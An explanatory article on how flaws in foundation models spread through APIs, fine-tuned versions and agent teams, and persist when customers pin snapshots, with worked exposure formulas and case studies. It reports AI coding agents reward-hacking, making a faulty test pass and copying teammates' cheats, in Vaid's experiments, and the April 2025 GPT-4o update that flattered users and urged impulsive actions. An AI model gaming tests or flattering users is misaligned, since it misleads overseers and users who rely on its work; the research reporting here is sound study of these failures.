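# How flaws in foundation models spread through APIs and persist in pinned versions

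## Models, version names and the products built on them

A foundation model is a large AI model that one developer trains on a broad collection of text, images and code, and that other organisations use for their own purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best-known sellers. A contract-review program, an airline's chat window and a coding assistant may all use the same model, and their users may never learn which one.

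A flaw in a foundation model can appear in many products at once. Here, a flaw means a repeatable fault in how a model behaves, whatever its cause. A downstream product is any application, agent or workflow that gets its answers from a model someone else built. If a model regularly misreads tables with merged cells, every downstream product that sends it such tables is liable to misread them too. Many downstream products also stay on one fixed version of a model after the developer has released a better one, so they keep the old version's flaws. How far a flaw spreads and how long it lasts therefore depend a good deal on who runs each part of the chain between model and user, and on what exactly a model's name refers to.

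### The parts of an AI product

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A large model has billions of them, and they store what it has learned, including its mistakes.

Most downstream products send requests over the internet to a computer that holds the model's weights, rather than hold the weights themselves. Each request is an API call. An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed format in which one program makes requests of another. An example call in OpenAI's *Working with evals* names a model, `gpt-6-astra`, and includes an instruction to sort a support ticket into Hardware, Software or Other, followed by a ticket about a monitor that won't turn on. The instruction is a system prompt, the standing text that a product's maker puts before whatever the user writes. OpenAI's format labels it a developer message.

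A fine-tuned version is a copy of a model whose weights a customer has adjusted by further training on its own examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider supplies the base model and the computers, and the customer supplies data and expertise. It gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on.

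An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose the next step, such as a web search or a change to a file. Agents make the chain harder to map. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that an agent may choose its tools while it runs, so the components involved can differ from one task to the next.

### One request, from the employee to the model and back

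Suppose the person with the dead monitor works for a company that rents its support tool from a software vendor. The employee types a complaint into a text box and, a few seconds later, sees a ticket in some team's queue. The employee can change only the wording of the complaint. The employer may be able to adjust some of the tool's settings, and can stop renting it.

The vendor's software turns the complaint into an API call. It fills in the model's name, adds the system prompt, and may attach material that the employee never typed, such as earlier tickets or pages from the company's manual. The vendor can see and change all of this, but it can see little of what happens next. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives this limited access to the upstream model as a reason why downstream developers struggle to explain their own products' predictions, since they cannot probe the model as they could one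 built in-house.

The call may go straight from the vendor to the model's developer, or it may pass through other companies first. One such intermediary is a gateway, a service that sits between products and several model providers. The gateway described in Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* authenticates each request and routes it to an available provider, so two identical tickets could end up on different companies' machines. Another is a cloud host, which runs the model and rents out access to it. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model under AWS's name for it, `openai.gpt-6-astra`. A customer who instead writes `global.openai.gpt-6-astra` allows AWS to handle the request in any region worldwide where it serves the model.

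A model's host necessarily receives the text sent to the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) separates the roles of model developer, host and application provider. It places usage data with both the host and the application, but notes that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host. One company can fill all three roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If the host is a different company from the developer, the developer may know little about its model's errors. If the developer has published the weights, the application provider can rent servers and host the model itself.

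The request reaches the host's machines and enters the serving stack, which is everything the provider runs around the weights. A router picks a machine, and safety classifiers (programs trained to spot prohibited content) screen the text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), sampling code picks a token, and these two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The provider can change any of these components and monitor the traffic for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that checks agents' work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review.

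For this ticket, the answer is the single word "Hardware". It travels back along the same route to the vendor's software, which reads it and assigns the ticket to the hardware team. If the answer had been "Software", the employee would be waiting for the wrong team, unable to tell whether the fault lay in the model, the host's machines or the vendor's prompt. Nobody else in the chain could tell immediately either. Neumann and Singh, who discuss a similar customer-service chatbot, find that typically each party can see and control only the components it manages, and no one can observe them all.

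### Snapshots and aliases

A vendor controls which model it gets mainly through the model name in its API call. The name can identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model's weights, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the vendor changing anything. The two kinds of name can look exactly alike. Pinning means naming one snapshot in the software so that the model does not change.

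Before the 4.6 generation of its Claude models, Anthropic put a date in each snapshot's identifier, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the date with the 4.6 generation. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, and it is "a common misconception" that the name will point to newer ones. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and gives each newer version a new one. A developer who learned from version 4.5 that an undated name is an alias will therefore be wrong about 4.6 and everything since, including the current `claude-opus-5-5`.

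OpenAI has used several naming patterns at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* lists `gpt-5.4` next to the dated `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05`. For the newer flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. The name `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, one of three models in that family. Another name, `chat-latest`, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the model it points to on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use.

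Google offers stable, preview, latest and experimental versions of its Gemini models. A stable name refers to a specific model that "usually" does not change, which is a looser commitment than Anthropic's. A latest name is an alias, and Google changes the model behind it with every new release of that variety, after two weeks' notice by email.

| Identifier | Provider | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
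| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Anthropic | A snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Anthropic | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | Anthropic | A snapshot, despite the missing date |
| `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` | OpenAI | A snapshot |
| `gpt-6-astra` | OpenAI | The only snapshot on offer for this model |
| `chat-latest` | OpenAI | An alias that follows ChatGPT |
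| `gemini-3.5-flash` | Google | A specific stable model |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google | An alias that changes with each release |

Version names confuse some customers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company running `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production asks whether the plain `gpt-5-mini` will survive the retirement of the dated version. OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for both names, so both will stop answering requests that day.

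Cloud hosts also use different names for the same model version. The snapshot called `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` in Anthropic's API is `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud, and Amazon adds a prefix and a suffix to Claude names. To find which of its products use a flawed version, a firm has to search its code for all of these names and for any alias that pointed to that version at the time.

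A correctly pinned name keeps an Anthropic model's weights constant, but the company reserves the right to change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. If a previously stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

### Three places where a flaw can sit

A flaw in a model's weights reaches customers of every host that runs the snapshot, and it persists for those who pin that version. To remove the flaw, the developer must train a new version, and each customer must then move to it. The developer can instead apply a patch, which suppresses the flaw without changing the weights. A mild example is the long-windedness of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic acknowledged at launch in April 2026. Whether it counts as a flaw is debatable, since Anthropic also credits it with better results on hard problems, but it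 is a trait of the model rather than of any one product.

Flaws in the serving stack can degrade a model's answers even when its weights are sound. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded Claude's output. One sent some requests to the wrong servers; in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted token generation on one type of chip. The third was a latent bug in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the hardware. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, on three kinds of hardware. A customer's chance of getting a bad answer therefore depended on the route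 the request took as well as the model it named. The provider had to fix the bugs, and customers did not have to change their software.

The third place is the product layer, the prompts, settings and code that turn a model into something people use. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in products such as Claude Code, the company's programming agent:

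- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a feature to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and removed it on 20 April.

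The API was unaffected, so other companies' products that called the same models directly did not inherit these faults.

In the third of those changes, Anthropic used a line in the product layer, in a product's prompt, to curb verbosity that came from the new model's weights. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but in a later, broader set of tests, the line lowered scores on one test by 3%, both for Opus 4.7 and for the older Opus 4.6, which had been less verbose to begin with.

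From the outside, all three kinds look much the same because each appears as worse answers. Some faults may not belong to any single component. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, a classifier labels the combination a crisis, and the model responds accordingly. The exchange ends in a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Testing the model alone would not have caught this.

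### Four intervals

A flaw's history can be divided into four periods. The first runs from the flaw's release until someone finds it, and the second ends when a fix exists. The third lasts until customers use the fix, and the fourth until someone has cleaned up the faulty output already produced. Exposure, the number of flawed outputs produced between the flaw's release and the last use of the flawed version, grows during the first three periods.

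The misrouting bug of 2025 gives a rough idea of how long each stage takes, at least for a fault in the serving stack. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, the bug began on 5 August and the company opened an investigation in about the first week of September. The routing fix followed on 4 September. Finding the bug therefore took roughly four weeks, and fixing it took days at most. The fix reached users of Anthropic's own services almost immediately, but customers of the cloud hosts waited longer. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports that the fix was complete on Vertex AI on 16 September and on Bedrock on 18 September, a day after Anthropic had marked its incident as resolved. The incident log covered only the company's own services.

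The third interval is likely to be far longer when the flaw is in the weights, because each customer has to migrate, which means moving the product to another model version and doing the testing and rewriting this requires. Providers usually allow months for it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to move to another, which gives their owners a reason to delay.

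The fourth interval can continue after the other three have ended. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had impaired both models' understanding of images. The model names did not change, and customers had nothing to install. But OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected workflows, because it could not correct the answers already in their systems.

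## How one model's flaw reaches the products that use it

A flaw in a model harms someone only when a product sends an input that triggers it and then uses the faulty answer. The flaw can reach a product through a direct API call, another product it is built on, a fine-tuned version of the model, or agents that read each other's output. It can also spread, more slowly, to new models that developers train on the older model's output.

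### One hundred products and one flaw

Suppose 100 companies each sell software that misreads 1% of invoices. If all 100 products process the same million invoices, they make a million errors in total, an average of one per invoice, whether or not they share a model.

If the products fail independently, about 634,000 invoices are misread by at least one product, most of them by only one or two. The chance that all 100 products misread a given invoice is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. If every error comes from one flaw that all 100 products share, they all misread the same 10,000 invoices.

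| | Independent failures | One fully shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Invoices that every product reads correctly | 36.6% | 99% |
| Invoices that ten or more products misread | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Invoices that all 100 products misread | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Sharing a model changes how failures cluster but not their average number. If products fail independently, a customer who doubts one reading can try another product and will get a correct answer 99% of the time. But if the flaw is fully shared, the second product repeats the error, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Real products lie in between. If half of each product's errors come from the shared model and half from its own code, all 100 products fail together on about 0.5% of invoices.

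Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the term to hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues extended it to systems that share only components, such as training data or a foundation model. They feared what they called outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same outcomes, especially bad ones, from every system they deal with. Their measure divides the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A score of 1 means that the systems fail together no more often than expected by chance. For example, if two products each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.01% of inputs. If they always fail together, both will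 fail on 1%, giving a score of 100.

### Direct API calls

Products that call the same snapshot share its flaws, such as a coding model's tendency to suggest an outdated library version with a known security hole. Their answers still vary because sampling is partly random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this random variation from consistent error in 15 small models that estimated quantities. The random parts of two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, but both answers included the model's typical error on that question. Averaging repeated answers from the same model therefore reduces random error but does not remove the flaw.

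A narrow task is the simplest protection against a model's flaws. The ticket sorter described earlier never receives a table with merged cells, so a flaw in reading such tables cannot affect it. It can also give only three answers, which rules out most kinds of invented detail. Any flaw in how the model classifies short complaints would still affect it.

A product's instructions may protect it less from the underlying model's flaws than its maker expects. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the documents that various models misclassified in three research tasks. In one task, the two highest overlaps in errors were between runs of the same model with different prompts. But those prompts were ordinary variations, and an instruction aimed at a known flaw might work better.

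Filters and human reviewers let fewer faulty answers through and can also break up the clusters. Suppose the 100 invoice companies share one flaw and each catches half of the resulting errors. This halves the total number of errors, but the clustering depends on whether their checks miss the same invoices. If the checks miss different invoices, each of the 10,000 difficult invoices still causes an error at about 50 companies, and almost none causes one at all 100. If all 100 companies buy the same check, 5,000 invoices cause errors at every company.

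A check that runs on a similar model can miss errors that both models make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used some models to grade the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more.

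### Products built on other products

*AI Supply Chains* gives the example of a hiring tool at the end of a chain. One company's software reads the text in scanned documents, a second tool extracts the relevant parts, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and the hiring tool uses that prediction. If the first program drops a line listing a job from a CV, the hiring tool scores the candidate without that job. An employer that can see only its direct supplier might buy two tools to check one against the other without knowing that both depend on the same model.

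The best evidence on such a chain in real use comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants by how they played short computer games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics kept an applicant's results on file for 330 days.

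Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. However many positions people applied to, it recommended rejecting them from every one more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Only 42 models were used by more than one employer, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. Most of the clustering of rejections therefore occurred across separate models that one vendor had built from shared parts.

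For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because that experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers rather than software recommendations.

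Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants kept to positions connected to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study had no separate measure of the applicants' abilities, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

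It is hard to find out which products depend on which models. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and the programs that use them. Only 2,008 listed the models they used, 2,975 in total, and 2,059 of those models appeared in just one application. The researchers could read an application's software libraries from a standard file, but for models they had to rely largely on what the uploaders chose to write.

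### Fine-tuned versions

A flaw in the base model is likely to survive fine-tuning if the new training does not address it. Kim and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models on one multiple-choice test, one of them a vision model based on a related text-only model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed even more often, on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

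Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 models on Hugging Face, 90.1% of those they examined, to 161 base models. Most chains of fine-tuning were at most two steps long, but one had 40 steps. Their program followed the descendants of each model it found, so the 90.1% describes families of published models, not the share of applications at risk.

Models built from the same foundation model do not always share the same failures. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others from CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. For a third group they used linear probing, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. They expected failures to cluster most with probing and least with training from scratch.

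Instead, the models trained from scratch failed together most, followed by the probed ones, then the fine-tuned ones. The researchers conjectured that the models trained from scratch had picked up the quirks of a single photo collection, while CLIP had learned from far more varied images. In a second experiment, with the language model RoBERTa, failures again clustered more with probing than with fine-tuning. That experiment included no models trained from scratch, and because its four tasks used unrelated texts, it could compare results only by gender, not by individual.

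Sharing data had a clearer effect. With loan and census records, models trained on the same records generally failed together more often than models trained on different records from the same source. These were all small classifiers by today's standards. A product that only adds a system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, as probing does, but the study did not test prompting.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and measured how strongly their errors correlated, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two versions shared more errors than different models did on average, but far from all of them.

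### Agents that read each other's output

In the invoice example, one product's error doesn't affect the next product. But agents that work together read each other's output, so one agent's error can become part of another's input. This can increase the average number of failures as well as how much they cluster.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

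Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of those working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, and the shared file brought out a tendency to cheat that the model already had.

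The instructions could also lead agents to cheat. In the first round, when there was nothing yet to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

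The habit did not always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. The spread seems to depend heavily on what an agent still has in its context.

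Vaid also tried several ways to contain the cheating:

- An AI reviewer running on the same model rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed visible, however, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated.
- A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat carried no label, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted.
- A second warning helped further. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

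The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't show which company's models are safest. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It remains unknown how often a first cheat appears in agents at work and whether other faults spread in the same way.

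Ordinary mistakes may also pass more easily between similar agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) models mathematically how a language model weighs an answer from an outside source. If two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors match what the receiving model already treats as plausible does more harm. Two agents that run on the same snapshot are an obvious case.

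### Errors that different companies' models share

A company can avoid some flaws by switching to another provider's model, but models from different companies often fail on the same inputs.

Commercial AI systems were already failing on the same inputs before today's chatbots. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied nine commercial systems for speech, text and images on 11 datasets from 2020 to 2022. In one test of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If they had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%. When a provider later improved its system, inputs that every system had failed made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of the improvement.

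Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

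Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers also estimated how many independent judges a group is equivalent to by dividing its size, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation. Six leading models with an average correlation of 0.44 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. By the same formula, 100 products whose failures had that average correlation would be equivalent to just over two independent products.

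On a test of classifying financial passages, *FinGREAT* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made 43 different errors between them, 27 of which they shared. Yet for all but two of the 483 passages, at least one of the study's 44 models was correct. It is hard to know which model to believe, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

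Some of this overlap comes from hard questions, ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key, rather than from similarities between the models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for some wrong answers being especially tempting. They found that, across 38 models and ten groups of tests, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing differed most in structure as for pairs whose writing differed least. A company that wants a real backup may therefore learn more from comparing two models' errors on its own task than from checking that the models have different makers.

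### The case for a shared model

The invoice example assumed that every product fails on 1% of inputs, with or without a shared model, but a company that built its own model might do much worse. If each of the 100 companies would misread 3% of invoices on its own, sharing a model with a 1% error rate would cut the total from three million errors to one million. The remaining errors would cluster, but for invoices that may be a worthwhile tradeoff.

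Widespread use of the same algorithm is less obviously good when a person needs only one success among many attempts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who kept getting turned down for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions, with mixed results. When each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants, more people got no interview if all firms used the same model. But even when 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The researchers then simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured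 candidates received several offers and could choose. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix.

A flaw in a shared model also has to be fixed only once, whereas a hundred companies with their own models would each have to find and fix their own flaws. The fix reaches every customer at once if nobody has to install anything, as with OpenAI's image-encoding fix, but a fix released as a new snapshot helps only the products that switch to it.

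## What aliases and pinned versions do to a flaw and its fix

When a developer fixes a flaw by training a new version, customers on an alias get the fix as soon as the provider moves the alias, while pinned customers keep the flaw until they migrate. If the new version introduces a flaw, all customers on the alias get it at once when the provider moves the alias, while pinned customers stay on the version they already had.

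Whether an alias or a pinned version is safer depends on which version has the flaw, how quickly someone finds it and how quickly customers on pinned versions switch to another.

### Counting the flawed outputs

A short formula gives the number of flawed outputs:

exposure = p × ∫ V(t) S(t) dt

Here p is the flaw rate per call, V(t) is the number of calls per day at time t, and S(t) is the share of those calls the flawed version answers. The integral is the total number of calls the flawed version answers from its release to its last use.

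Suppose customers make 10 million calls a day to a hypothetical model that gives a flawed answer to 1 call in 10,000, or 1,000 flawed outputs a day. If the developer needs 30 days to find the flaw and release a corrected snapshot, the model will have produced 30,000 flawed outputs by then, whether customers use an alias or a pinned version.

If all customers use an alias and the provider moves it on the day of the fix, S drops from 1 to 0 and there are no more flawed outputs. If every customer is instead pinned to the old version, and half of the calls still on it move to the new one every 60 days, then S(t) = 2^(−t/60), where t is the number of days since the fix. The area under this curve is 60 / ln 2, or about 86.6 days of full traffic, which means about 86,600 more flawed outputs, nearly three times as many as before the fix.

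If the provider shuts down the flawed version 180 days after the fix, the number of flawed outputs that follow the fix falls only from about 86,600 to 75,700, because by then the share of calls still using that version has halved three times, to an eighth. Faster migration helps far more. If half of the remaining calls moved every 14 days, about 20,200 flawed outputs would follow the fix, even without a shutdown.

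S measures calls, so one large customer who delays can matter more than hundreds of small ones. The flaw rate is an average over all products, including those that never trigger the flaw.

In practice, a provider may not move an alias on the day it releases a new version. OpenAI released new snapshots of four small audio models on 15 December 2025 and moved their aliases on 13 January 2026. At the example's rates, that 29-day delay would add 29,000 flawed outputs for customers on the alias. A pinned customer who switched to the new version on the day of its release would avoid them.

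### When the update brings the flaw

Now suppose the old version is sound and an update introduces the flaw at the same rate, again with 30 days until a fix. If all customers use an alias, they receive 30,000 flawed outputs. If all are pinned and adopt the update at the earlier pace, only 29% of calls have moved to it by day 30, and customers have received about 4,650 flawed outputs by then.

If the customers who moved return to the old snapshot as soon as the developer announces the flaw, the count stops at 4,650. If they instead wait and move to the corrected version at their usual pace, they receive about 25,350 more, which brings the total to 30,000, the same as with the alias. Most customers skip the flawed version, but the rest stay on it long enough to make up the difference.

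| Illustrative flawed outputs | All customers on an alias | All customers pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the old version, before the fix | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Flaw in the old version, after the fix | 0 | 86,600, or 75,700 with a shutdown after 180 days |
| Flaw in the update, before the fix | 30,000 | 4,650 |
| Flaw in the update, after the fix | 0 | 0 if customers go back at once, 25,350 if they move at their usual pace |

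Pinning protects best against a bad update if the old snapshot is still available and customers hear about the flaw quickly. When OpenAI moved the audio aliases in January 2026, it named the previous snapshots for anyone who needed them. Early detection further widens the gap between customers on an alias and pinned customers. If someone finds the flaw after four days, customers on an alias have received 4,000 flawed outputs, while pinned customers who return to the old snapshot at once have received about 90.

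### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users are in much the same position as API customers who use an alias. In 2025 they could choose GPT-4o from a menu, but OpenAI decided which version of GPT-4o they got.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version, and it finished the next day. OpenAI told users to expect better decisions about what to save in memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive manner. The new version was also sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

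Complaints spread on social media. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.

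On 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed on 29 April.

The flawed version was thus in use for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI did not publish how often the flaw appeared in answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate users' exposure to it.

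At first, an OpenAI employee blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the Sunday change. The earlier copy instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as a conversation went on. OpenAI later put most of the blame on training, which fits its decision to replace the whole model a day after changing the prompt.

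### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flaw

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

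Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.

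OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of everyone else. The small group seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because the same kind of rating had helped to train the model. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattering people is likely to earn it in the test as well.

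The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy. Adler also asks what those tests would have shown and whether the rollback solved the problem.

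After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and report back. A small trial keeps S in the formula low during the search for flaws. In the example, sending 1% of calls to the flawed update for 30 days would produce 300 flawed outputs instead of 30,000. But a trial helps only if it measures the right thing. The A/B test was also a small trial, and OpenAI launched the update partly because the result was encouraging.

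### Whether products outside ChatGPT received the update

OpenAI introduced the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` in August 2024 to give other companies access to the newest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. If the alias received the April update, the products that used it probably became more sycophantic without any change to their own code.

Reports conflict on whether the update had reached the API. On launch day, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that it was available only in ChatGPT and not yet in the API. The next day, The Decoder wrote that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, though this may only describe how the alias normally worked.

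OpenAI's records do not show whether the alias received the April update. The ChatGPT release notes for 27 March 2025 state that the alias had received that month's update, but the notes for 25 April do not mention the API. OpenAI's developer changelog lists no April update to the alias, but it omits the March update too, so the omission proves little. The alias most likely did not have the new version at launch, but it could have received it in the three days before the rollback began.

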